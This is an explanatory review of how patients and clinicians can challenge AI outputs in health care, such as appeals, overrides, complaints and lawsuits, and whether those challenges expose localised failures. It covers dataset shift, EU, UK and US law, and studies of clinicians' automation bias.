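# Challenging AI decisions in health care: whether appeals, overrides and complaints expose local failures

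## What counts as challenging an AI decision, and what is a localised failure?

Hospitals, insurers and patients use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who is ill, what treatment they should have and who will pay for it. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a program finds statistical patterns in the records of past patients and applies them to new patients. Some outputs are wrong, and the people they affect can sometimes object. Contestability is the degree to which people affected by an AI output, or working with it, can dispute it and have it reconsidered.

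A dispute can correct the decision in one person's case. It can also be a sign that a system is failing a whole class of patients, in which case acting on it could help people who never complained. The developer, which builds the system and can change it, can act on such a sign. So can the deployer, which is the hospital, insurer or public body that uses the system.

### Where AI enters decisions about care

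Clinical decision support is software that uses fixed rules or machine learning to give clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, who was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's AI system flagged a newly arrived woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and reasoned that her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, to raise her blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case.

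Insurers use AI at a different point, when they decide whether to pay. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate is suing. The dispute centres on nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care that patient should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. A spokesperson for naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool, rejected this account of its role in CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage, lawsuit claims*, saying that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need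 and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

Public programmes have begun to use AI in the same way. Since January 2026, a federal pilot called WISeR has applied AI-assisted prior authorization to certain services in six states under traditional Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Prior authorization means that a payer must approve care before it will pay for it. The agency in charge says that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay (Mondaq, *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

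Other systems deal with the patient directly. In a Utah pilot, a chatbot renews prescriptions, and Scientific American reports that physician associations opposed the removal of human oversight. If the chatbot renews a drug that a patient's kidneys can no longer tolerate, no nurse is there to object, so the patient has to spot the problem, probably without the training to do it.

### Challenge and recourse

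A challenge is any act that disputes an AI output. Hart's refusal was an override, which is a clinician's decision to go against an output or alert, sometimes with a recorded reason. An appeal is a formal request to review a decision and reverse it if it is wrong. A complaint is any statement by a patient or clinician to the hospital, the insurer, the developer or a regulator that something went wrong. An incident report describes an event, including a near miss, so that others can learn from it. Hart's case is *Incident 1374* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports. A lawsuit brings the dispute before a court, often long after the care took place.

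A challenge may target a system's purpose as well as its result. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* points out that a system prompted from an insurer's perspective may favour different outcomes from one prompted from a patient's, even when the clinical facts are identical. A patient could accept that the prediction is accurate and still dispute how the insurer uses it.

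A person who seeks recourse asks what to change to get a different decision next time. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish recourse, in which the person takes the decision as valid, from contestation, in which the person thinks it may be mistaken. For example, an insurer might refuse to pay for back surgery because its records show no course of physiotherapy. A patient who then does the physiotherapy is using recourse, but one who did it last year and whose records never arrived has grounds for a challenge. Both may eventually get surgery, but only the challenge contains evidence of a fault. If the insurer's data feed is losing physiotherapy records, patients who repeat the treatment without complaint make the loss harder to detect.

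Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse is cooperative, while contestation is adversarial. An institution has little reason to hide advice on how to qualify next time, but it may have a strong incentive to hide an error, since discovery can damage trust in it or expose it to liability.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong rather than merely unwelcome. Let *y* be the fact that the decision maker wants to know but cannot observe, such as whether a patient still needs nursing care. A decision is "normatively" contestable if it misjudges *y*. Because nobody predicts perfectly, decision makers set a threshold τ and act when the probability of *y*, given the patient's features *x*, exceeds it. A decision is "epistemically" contestable if it differs from what the true probability *p*(*x*) would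 warrant at that threshold. In practice the deployer has only a model's estimate of *p* and the recorded version of *x*, so a bad model or a bad record can lead to a wrong decision.

They then name evidence that should, by a decision maker's own standards, make it reconsider. Equally well-supported models may disagree about the person. A feature value may be wrong, and correcting it may change the decision, as with the missing physiotherapy. Or evidence outside the model's inputs may overrule its prediction. Hart's catheter was roughly this last kind of evidence, though it counted against the treatment and left open whether the woman had sepsis.

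How much evidence a challenger needs depends on what the challenge is for. Huang and Grote separate a triggering standard, which is enough evidence to start a review, from an overturn standard, which is enough to reverse the decision. They define contestability by the triggering standard. This lower standard is important for learning about a system, because a dozen challenges that each fail to overturn a decision could still, taken together, point to a common fault.

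Their definition is otherwise narrow. It covers a layperson disputing one fully automated decision, and leaves the soundness of the model as a whole to the experts who must justify its use. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, define contestability more broadly, as a property that lets people influence either an immediate outcome or the system's future decisions. Health care needs something closer to the broader definition, because clinicians do much of the disputing and a person often decides how to act on the system's output before it affects the patient.

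### What makes a failure local

A localised failure is a fault that mainly affects one site, one patient group or the period after one change, and that average performance figures can hide. For example, a model used at 20 hospitals of equal size might be correct for 95% of patients at 19 of them and for 70% at the last. The overall figure would be 93.75%, close to the 95% at most sites, but patients at the last hospital would face six times the error rate of patients elsewhere. Averages can also hide a failure that develops over time within one hospital. *TRIAGE*, a work on how to assess clinical AI, warns that stable aggregate figures can conceal drift within vulnerable populations.

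You cannot tell from a single error whether it belongs to such a cluster. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. The pattern behind the rating is reasonable, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern does not fit him. The error may be one of the scattered mistakes that any model makes. If the model is wrong about vegans with thalassemia as a group, however, this is a localised failure, and Yaojun's challenge is the first clue to it.

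Most of the usual causes of localised failure are forms of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it runs on. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) groups these causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour.

A model may fail locally because the patients differ from those it was developed on. A model developed at an academic hospital may work poorly in a community clinic, and an urban hospital that buys rural practices changes its patient population while the model stays the same. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which caused spurious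 alerts.

Problems caused by local data codes are harder to see. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues, 2024) describes connecting a model to hospital data that held around ten variables for blood pressure, depending on the type of measurement, the patient's position and other factors. Somebody has to choose the right one at each new site. Hospitals also revise their coding systems. A model built on ICD-9 diagnoses may be inaccurate where staff now use ICD-10, which defines some conditions differently.

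A change of software can have a similar effect. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care whose performance deteriorated suddenly when one data management product replaced another. The new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Nobody had altered the model, and the remedy was to modify its inputs.

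Changes in workflow can also distort a model's output. Many predictive models depend on clinicians' orders for laboratory tests, because the decision to order a test carries information about the patient, as does the result. Finlayson and colleagues note that if a hospital adds such a test to a standard bundle that everyone receives, risk scores may rise artificially. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) calls such changes in the availability, timing or meaning of data "workflow-induced drift".

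A model's failures may be easier to notice, and so to challenge, if it once worked well locally. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* separates temporal drift, which develops over time, from setting drift, which comes from using a model somewhere unlike the place where it was trained. Nurses who have seen an alert work well for a year may well notice when it stops doing so. Nurses at a hospital where the model fitted badly from the first day have no better period to compare it with.

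A silent failure, such as an alert that never appears, gives people at the point of care nothing visible to object to. Hart could refuse because a flag had flashed on a screen. If the system had failed to flag a woman who did have sepsis, Hart would have had no output to override. Challenges therefore tend to concern false alarms and denied claims rather than missed diagnoses. Kopanitsa describes a related problem, silent performance degradation, in which a system keeps producing predictions after its inputs and outputs have lost their clinical meaning.

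### One product at many sites

A developer usually sells the same system to many deployers. naviHealth provided nH Predict to both UnitedHealth and Humana. Epic's sepsis model ran at 24 hospitals in four health systems, and its alerts there jumped after the pandemic began, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

A fault can repeat across sites in two ways. If it lies in the shared product, such as its training data or a new version, every deployer that installs that version gets the fault at about the same time. If it lies in how the product reacts to a local condition, it appears at each site only when that condition does. For example, one hospital may adopt new codes in March and another in October, which gives the first time to warn the second. A mistake that one hospital's engineers made in connecting the data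 may never recur elsewhere, though others could easily make the same one.

This also determines who can repair what. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, hold developers responsible for data provenance, version control and stated limitations. They hold health organisations responsible for local validation, workflow, monitoring and incident response. A hospital can withdraw an alert or rewrite its protocol, but it often cannot retrain the model.

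### From one challenge to a fix at every site

For a challenge to protect people other than the challenger, a chain of events has to run to its end:

1. Someone notices that an output looks wrong.
2. That person has a way to dispute it.
3. A reviewer looks at the case again.
4. Someone records what happened and what the review found.
5. Someone pools the record with others like it.
6. The evidence reaches a person or organisation able to change the system.
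7. They act on it, by repairing the system, restricting its use or switching it off.
8. The fix, or at least a warning, reaches the other sites.

Losses along such a chain multiply. If each step succeeded four times in five, given that the previous one had, about one challenge in six would get to the end. In practice, a serious enough event can skip the pooling step, and many challenges to the same fault make it more likely that at least one gets to the end.

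The early steps depend heavily on whether objecting seems worth the trouble. Finlayson and colleagues ask hospitals to make reporting easy and to tell clinicians that their concern has been registered and, where appropriate, acted on. The middle of the chain depends on what people write down. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that a report identify the product and version, its intended use, the clinical setting, the state of the inputs, the output and its uncertainty, the user's response, what was done next, the severity, the affected subgroup, any corrective action and any recurrence. Where possible, it should also give a denominator, the number of times the system was used. Nobody can connect a cluster of complaints to an update without knowing the version. If the denominator is missing, ten reports from one hospital may mean only that the hospital is large. Moreira and colleagues also caution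 that individual grievances may not address systemic harms unless they are pooled.

Even a well-documented challenge can go to people who cannot fix the problem. In Hart's case, the sepsis flag may have been correct. The danger came from a protocol that required fluids after a flag without allowing for kidney failure, and the hospital would be responsible for rewriting it. Retraining the model to detect sepsis more accurately would not protect the next dialysis patient from the same order.

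A case can be corrected without correcting the system, and vice versa. Hart and the physician changed one woman's treatment, but that alone did not change the alert or the protocol. A successful appeal in Lokken's position would have secured payment for his care and left nH Predict as it was. A developer may also repair a model too late to help the patient whose complaint exposed the fault. The formal definition from Moreira and colleagues counts both correcting a decision and adapting a system as successful contestation, so a system could qualify as contestable while the same error kept affecting new patients. Michigan corrected the system only for itself when it switched off its sepsis alert. Other hospitals with the same model still had to find the problem themselves or hear about it from someone.

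## Can patients challenge an AI output about their care?

A patient can always tell a doctor that she disagrees with a diagnosis, but she may not know that a computer contributed to it, and hospital staff may not be required to explain the output or review it. Two philosophers have argued in detail that hospitals owe her the means to contest it. The law gives her only parts of what they ask for, and its strongest rights cover decisions made without meaningful involvement from a clinician, which are rare in hospitals.

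### The argument for a right to contest

European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer profiles them. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, point out that this is vague. A hospital might only have to say that a machine reached the diagnosis from health data, or it might have to show why the diagnosis was scientifically the best available. They argue that the information's purpose is to let the patient contest the decision. They consider a bare right to say "I disagree" empty, so they conclude that the hospital must give the patient enough information to object effectively.

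One paper lists four things a patient might contest and ties each to an interest that patients already have a right to protect. Together, the four require 13 items of information.

| What the patient may contest | Interest at stake | Information she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Use of her data | Privacy, and safety from errors in the data | Types of data used; their sources |
| Bias | Freedom from discrimination | The training data; who labelled them; which tests for bias the system has had |
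| Performance | Safety from misdiagnosis | The system's accuracy; how testers measured it; the key indicators behind this diagnosis; the alternatives and their probabilities; what would prompt a rethink |
| Division of labour between AI and staff | Safety from a badly organised process | What the AI did; what the staff did; who is legally responsible |

Suppose a system rates a nodule in a woman's lung as probably malignant. If she learns that the rating relied heavily on a smoking history from an old referral letter, she can reply that she has never smoked.

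The hospital does not have to give every patient all 13 items. Ploug and Holm expect most patients to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation. The only thing staff must tell every patient is that they received and used AI advice, because a patient who does not know this cannot ask for the rest. Developers and deployers must have the other items ready, and deployers must train staff to provide them.

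Some writers on explainable AI have proposed a much stricter test: a person should be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Deep learning would fail this test. Ploug and Holm argue that their own list would not reduce accuracy, because it mostly concerns how people built and tested the system. They concede that hospitals would have to pay to gather the information and train staff. The key indicators may be harder to supply than they acknowledge. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, warns that current techniques for explaining a complex model after the fact can produce plausible accounts that do not match its internal logic. A patient might then dispute a factor that hardly affected the result.

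The list also does little to reveal local failures. It includes the system's accuracy and how testers measured it, but it does not require a test at the patient's own hospital. In the earlier example of 20 hospitals, staff at the one where the model does badly could truthfully quote the reassuring overall accuracy figure, and the patient would probably drop her challenge.

Ploug and Holm limit their argument to diagnosis, where they assume everyone should be acting in the patient's interest. They suggest that people may need stronger rights where interests conflict, such as in law and finance. An insurer's decision about whether to pay for care seems to be another such case.

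### Expertise and second opinions

Patients may not be able to make much use of such information. Ankolekar reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or applying the health information they need, and that many highly educated people struggle with medical statistics. A patient who learns a system's false positive rate may be no better able to object to its output.

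But patients have information that the system lacks. In *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021) quote a patient who had found procedures in their own chart that never took place. A patient has to meet only what Huang and Grote call the triggering standard, and does not have to prove that the output was wrong. An expert can take over from there.

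A patient can recognise a false entry in her record, but she can seldom recognise bias or poor performance, because these show up across many patients and she sees only her own result. Ploug and Holm want hospital staff to help her work out whether she has good grounds for a challenge. Staff could help with the statistics, but the first person to judge her challenge would then be an employee of the organisation she is challenging.

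A patient who doubts a diagnosis can also ask another doctor for a second opinion, without knowing anything about AI. For someone with a worrying scan, this is often a better remedy than challenging the AI output, because it addresses whether she is ill. A separate way to challenge the output might therefore seem unnecessary.

A second opinion is less useful if it isn't independent, though, and the second doctor may use the same product or see the first result before forming a view. Ankolekar cites a study in which incorrect AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience more likely to misread mammograms. A second opinion also doesn't address misuse of data, and an insurer may disregard it.

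For other patients, the main drawback of a second opinion is that it usually corrects the error only for the person who sought it. If a doctor elsewhere overturns the diagnosis, the first hospital may never learn that its system was wrong. A formal challenge at the first hospital at least alerts an organisation that uses the system to the disagreement.

### European data protection law

The best-known legal right in this area is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The rules are tighter for decisions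 based on health data, which require explicit consent or a public-interest ground in law.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which excludes most clinical AI. In *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024), van Kolfschooten distinguishes systems that assist a clinician, systems that decide but pass some cases to a person, and systems that act alone. The first kind is the most common. If a dermatologist looks at a mole, reads the software's classification and then makes a diagnosis, a person has made the decision and Article 22 probably does not apply.

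Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful, according to the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection regulators. The person must be competent to assess the decision and able to change it. A doctor who approves every output without reading it would not meet this standard. Many cases are less clear, because clinicians may review the output properly and still defer to it too readily.

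The EU's Court of Justice widened the right somewhat in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, calculated credit scores that banks used when deciding on loans. The court held that producing the score could itself be the automated decision, even though a bank made the final choice, because a low score almost always led to a refusal. Van Kolfschooten thinks the same reasoning could apply to medical AI, depending on how much weight clinicians give to the output in each case. A patient relying on this reasoning would have to show what clinicians usually do with the system's advice. The best evidence would be how often they override it, and the hospital holds that figure.

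Ankolekar calls the result a paradox, because the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their legal claim to an explanation. That oversight may also give patients little protection. Van Kolfschooten cites an experiment by Jabbour and others in which clinicians had great difficulty recognising systematically biased models, even when shown image-based explanations.

Van Kolfschooten describes partly automated software that sorts images into positive and negative and shows a clinician only the borderline ones. A patient whom it wrongly cleared would have a strong case under Article 22, since no doctor saw her scan. But she would have no reason to bring it, because the hospital has told her she is well. A right that depends on the patient to invoke it does little about silent failures like this one.

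Under Article 16 of the GDPR, people can have inaccurate personal data corrected, whether a person or an automated system used it. The woman with the false smoking history could use this right to correct her record, but it does not oblige anyone to run the prediction again.

### The EU AI Act after the digital omnibus

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a clinician is involved in the decision. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems and that significantly affect someone in a way the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not have to reconsider it.

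The drawback of Article 86 is that it covers only high-risk AI systems whose use is listed in Annex III. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a product regulated under Annex I, such as a medical device. Most high-risk medical systems are in this second group, so a patient whose scan an AI system misread would usually have no claim under the article, although Ankolekar writes as if it covered high-risk medical systems generally. Van Kolfschooten slightly overstates the limit by saying that the article explicitly excludes medical devices. The article does not mention them, and a device could still be covered if its use is listed in Annex III.

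Annex III covers emergency patient triage, decisions on whether someone qualifies for public benefits (including health services), and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. It does not mention decisions on individual insurance claims. Triage software may fall under both annexes. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, such systems may qualify as medical devices, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the draft, which dates from May 2026, will not be binding even when final.

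The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, then postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It did not change the wording of Article 86, which falls under the Act's general start date. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that this date stayed at 2 August 2026.

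The right to an explanation under Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but the omnibus postponed Article 6, the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, until December 2027. The text supports two readings. A hospital could argue that until then there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to apply to. A patient could reply that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 as well and did not.

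Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private hospital that installs triage software in 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never owe its patients an explanation under the Act, even if changes in its patient population altered the software's accuracy.

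The omnibus also left Article 85 unamended. This article allows anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act to complain to the national market surveillance authority, and it is not limited to systems listed in Annex III. For localised failures, a complaint could be more useful than an explanation, because the authority can act against a developer and so protect patients at other sites. Article 85 does not promise the complainant a new decision about her own care. Complaints will also have limited use until the postponed duties apply, because developers cannot breach those duties before then.

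### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22. The new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026 and treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations can now make many more such decisions, provided they tell the person and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Parliament kept tighter limits for decisions that use health data, so the change matters less in medicine than in banking. A British patient still has to show that the clinician's part in the decision was not meaningful.

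American patients have no general federal right to an explanation or human review of an AI output about their care. Federal privacy rules let them ask a provider to amend an inaccurate record, a right roughly similar to the one in Article 16 of the GDPR. People whose insurer refuses to pay have separate rights of appeal, and some states restrict the use of AI in those refusals.

Colorado has come closest to a broader right. Its 2024 AI Act would have let people correct the data behind an adverse decision, including in health care, and appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible. The legislature delayed that law and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189. The new law keeps a form of human review after an adverse outcome, but only to the extent commercially reasonable. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 Coloradans cannot yet use either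 version.

### Whether patients are told, and what they can do next

These rights are of little use to someone who does not know that AI played a part. Van Kolfschooten finds it unclear whether European health professionals' duty to inform their patients requires them to disclose each use of AI. The AI Act will require deployers to tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them, but the omnibus postponed this duty to December 2027.

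California has a disclosure rule with the same weakness as Article 22. Since 2025, its health facilities have had to label clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients and tell patients how to reach a human. The rule does not apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, so even a quick review can leave the patient unaware that AI wrote it.

Even patients who know that AI was involved in their care may get an explanation they cannot use. Ankolekar imagines a radiologist whose software gives a nodule an 87% probability of malignancy and highlights part of the scan. When the patient asks why the software classed it as cancer, the radiologist realises that she cannot explain it. More technical detail may make things worse, because overloaded patients tend to defer to the doctor. Ankolekar proposes telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is,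 where it is known to perform poorly and what the alternatives are. Hospitals could then question patients after the appointment to check that they understood these points. Telling patients about known weaknesses would do the most to expose a local fault, provided that the hospital has looked for them.

Some patients would rather avoid AI than challenge its output. European patients can generally refuse a procedure, but van Kolfschooten notes that this does not guarantee them a human decision or treatment without AI. Yu (2026) similarly argues in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* that any right to refuse means little without a clinically reasonable alternative. In an emergency there may be no time to offer one, and unconscious patients and young children cannot choose for themselves. Opting out is also difficult in practice when a system runs in the background. If a sepsis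 alert monitors everyone on a ward, staff would have to exclude a single bed and might have no comparable alternative for that patient.

Refusal also produces less information than a challenge, because a patient who opts out leaves no disputed output to examine. If the people who distrust a system most are those it serves worst, their opting out could even make its record look better.

### What patients say they want

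Richardson and colleagues held 15 focus groups with 87 patients between November 2019 and February 2020, using case studies to make the technology concrete. Participants were generally enthusiastic about AI in medicine, but they wanted to be able to opt out of it and to dispute or correct recommendations they thought were wrong. One said of AI that collects data and makes assumptions, "if it's wrong, I would [want to] be able to correct it".

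They also expected their doctors to catch most mistakes first. Many saw the doctor as a safeguard who stays responsible for the patient whatever the software recommends. If patients rely on doctors in this way, it may be that few will challenge an output themselves, even where they have a right to.

These groups were not typical of patients. About 93% of the participants were white and 45% had worked in health care or health science, which probably made them more confident about questioning a medical decision. None reported that AI had affected their own care, so they were describing what they would want, not what they had done. AI may have affected some participants' care without anyone telling them.

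Research from outside medicine gives more detail on what people need to contest a decision. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, asking each to imagine that an Amsterdam system for detecting illegal holiday lets had flagged them. The participants wanted help understanding and contesting the decision, including from other people in the same position. A homeowner facing a fine is in a very different situation from a patient with a diagnosis. Still, contact with others would be especially valuable in medicine, because patients who compare results might notice a pattern that none of them could see alone.

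### Where patients have obtained redress

In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) looked at what happens after AI has harmed someone. In February 2025, Mansi searched two trackers of American litigation and AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents. Entries qualified if they came from the United States, patient care was or could have been affected, and the AI was involved in a task that physicians normally perform. Mansi selected 93 of the 2,207 AIAAIC entries for closer reading and kept 19 reported harms from those. The trackers yielded 12 legal entries. Mansi and Riedl then classified all 31 by the physician's task involved, using a list they had drawn up with a physician.

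The 31 entries cover fewer than 31 events because the researchers deliberately kept duplicates from different databases. Three lawsuits appear twice among the legal entries, so there are nine separate lawsuits. By a count of their published list, seven of the 31 entries concern nH Predict, the program at issue in the Lokken case.

Of the 31 entries, 23 concerned clinical decision-making, and in 20 of those the AI's user was not a physician. Most were insurers refusing claims or state agencies cutting benefits. None of the 31 entries involved a claim against a physician over a decision made with AI. Article 22 and the ideal of a doctor who checks the output both assume that the clinician stands between the patient and the AI. But in these cases the patient's own doctor had often already recommended the care, and the AI's user overruled the doctor.

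How people sought redress depended on who was using the system. Mansi and Riedl found five entries outside clinical decision-making about tools meant for physicians, and report that most of these tools were withdrawn after complaints of poor performance. Patients went to court over systems used by insurers and state agencies. Judges stopped several state systems fairly quickly with injunctions and ordered the states to restore their earlier methods. Private insurers kept their systems running for longer.

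Mansi and Riedl conclude that patients have had no option but to sue, but their method cannot establish that. Two of their three sources list only lawsuits, and the third collects controversies that attracted public attention. A patient who complained to a hospital and had the error corrected would probably appear in none of them. Mansi and Riedl also say the sample is neither exhaustive nor representative. The contrast with physicians' complaints is suggestive, but it is based on only a few tools.

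Many of the lawsuits were class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Class actions have an advantage over individual challenges because lawyers can pool the cases and bring them before a court with the power to stop the system. They are much better suited to challenging a benefits formula that cuts care for thousands of people at once, and notifies each of them by letter, than to challenging a misdiagnosis. Patients misdiagnosed because of a model's errors at a single hospital may each believe they were unlucky, and may have no way to find one another.

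## What happens when clinicians override or report an AI output?

Many patients in Richardson's focus groups expected their doctors to catch an AI system's mistakes. A clinician who spots one can often protect the patient at once by overriding the output. The override helps other patients only if the clinician records what was wrong and the record reaches someone who can change the system. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from older alerts that follow fixed rules.

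### Whether clinicians notice wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted diagnosis and notes that it seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Reviewers scored the physicians'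 reasoning without knowing which group each was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

That gap is an average over all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, each planted error lowered scores on its case by about 28 points on average. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Errors in half of cases are far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the trial measures how physicians respond to bad advice but gives little indication of how often they would encounter it.

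A doctor can also agree with a wrong output without being influenced by it, since a case that misleads the software may well mislead people too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) allowed for this by running an AI assistant in the background even when the doctor could not see it. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the assistant was visible in a random selection of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see the assistant and 38.8% where the doctor could not.

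On those figures, about two thirds of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have happened anyway, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The assistant also helped overall, as the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

Most experiments still find that incorrect AI advice lowers clinicians' performance. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports this result in nine of ten studies. The drop was especially steep in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Ankolekar cites, for which *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the figures. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed were AI suggestions. The first ten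 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

Working conditions, as well as experience, affect how clinicians use AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, participants relied more on the AI under time pressure, and those who reported more professional experience relied on it less. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), Zhu, Sui and colleagues gave 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists a system that displayed the evidence behind its predictions. Senior clinicians examined the data to test the system's reasoning, while juniors used it more as a framework for their own reasoning.

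These differences make it hard to compare override rates between hospitals. A busy hospital with mostly junior staff would probably override fewer of the same errors than a quieter one with senior staff. Its low override rate might then look like a sign that the system works well there.

Clinicians who disagree with an AI are often wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the recommendation in 499 cases. They accepted the recommendation in 79.2% of these, and when they rejected it they were right only 31.7% of the time. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion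 and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

In the ear study, a clinician's rejection was useful evidence that a recommendation was wrong. Only 4.1% of accepted recommendations were wrong, compared with at least 31.7% of rejected ones, so a rejected recommendation was nearly eight times as likely to be an error. A hospital that reviewed every rejection would spend a lot of its time on correct outputs, but it would still find errors much faster than by checking outputs at random.

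Better interfaces may help clinicians recognise which outputs to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the combined judgements of three language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. Such a rating can warn only of errors that those models can detect. If a hospital's data feed had dropped a patient's allergy, all the models would presumably have the same incomplete record.

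### Why a clinician may keep quiet

A clinician who thinks an AI output is wrong still has to decide whether disagreeing is worth the trouble. Disagreeing can take extra time and reduce the clinician's confidence, and going along with the tool avoids both. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports a study in which NHS clinicians held mock consultations about insulin treatment and caesarean sections, with actors as patients and a prototype standing in for an AI tool. One clinician who got a surprising recommendation said that in real life they would have taken extra time to go through the guidelines. Another disagreed with the tool and lacked confidence for the rest of the consultation.

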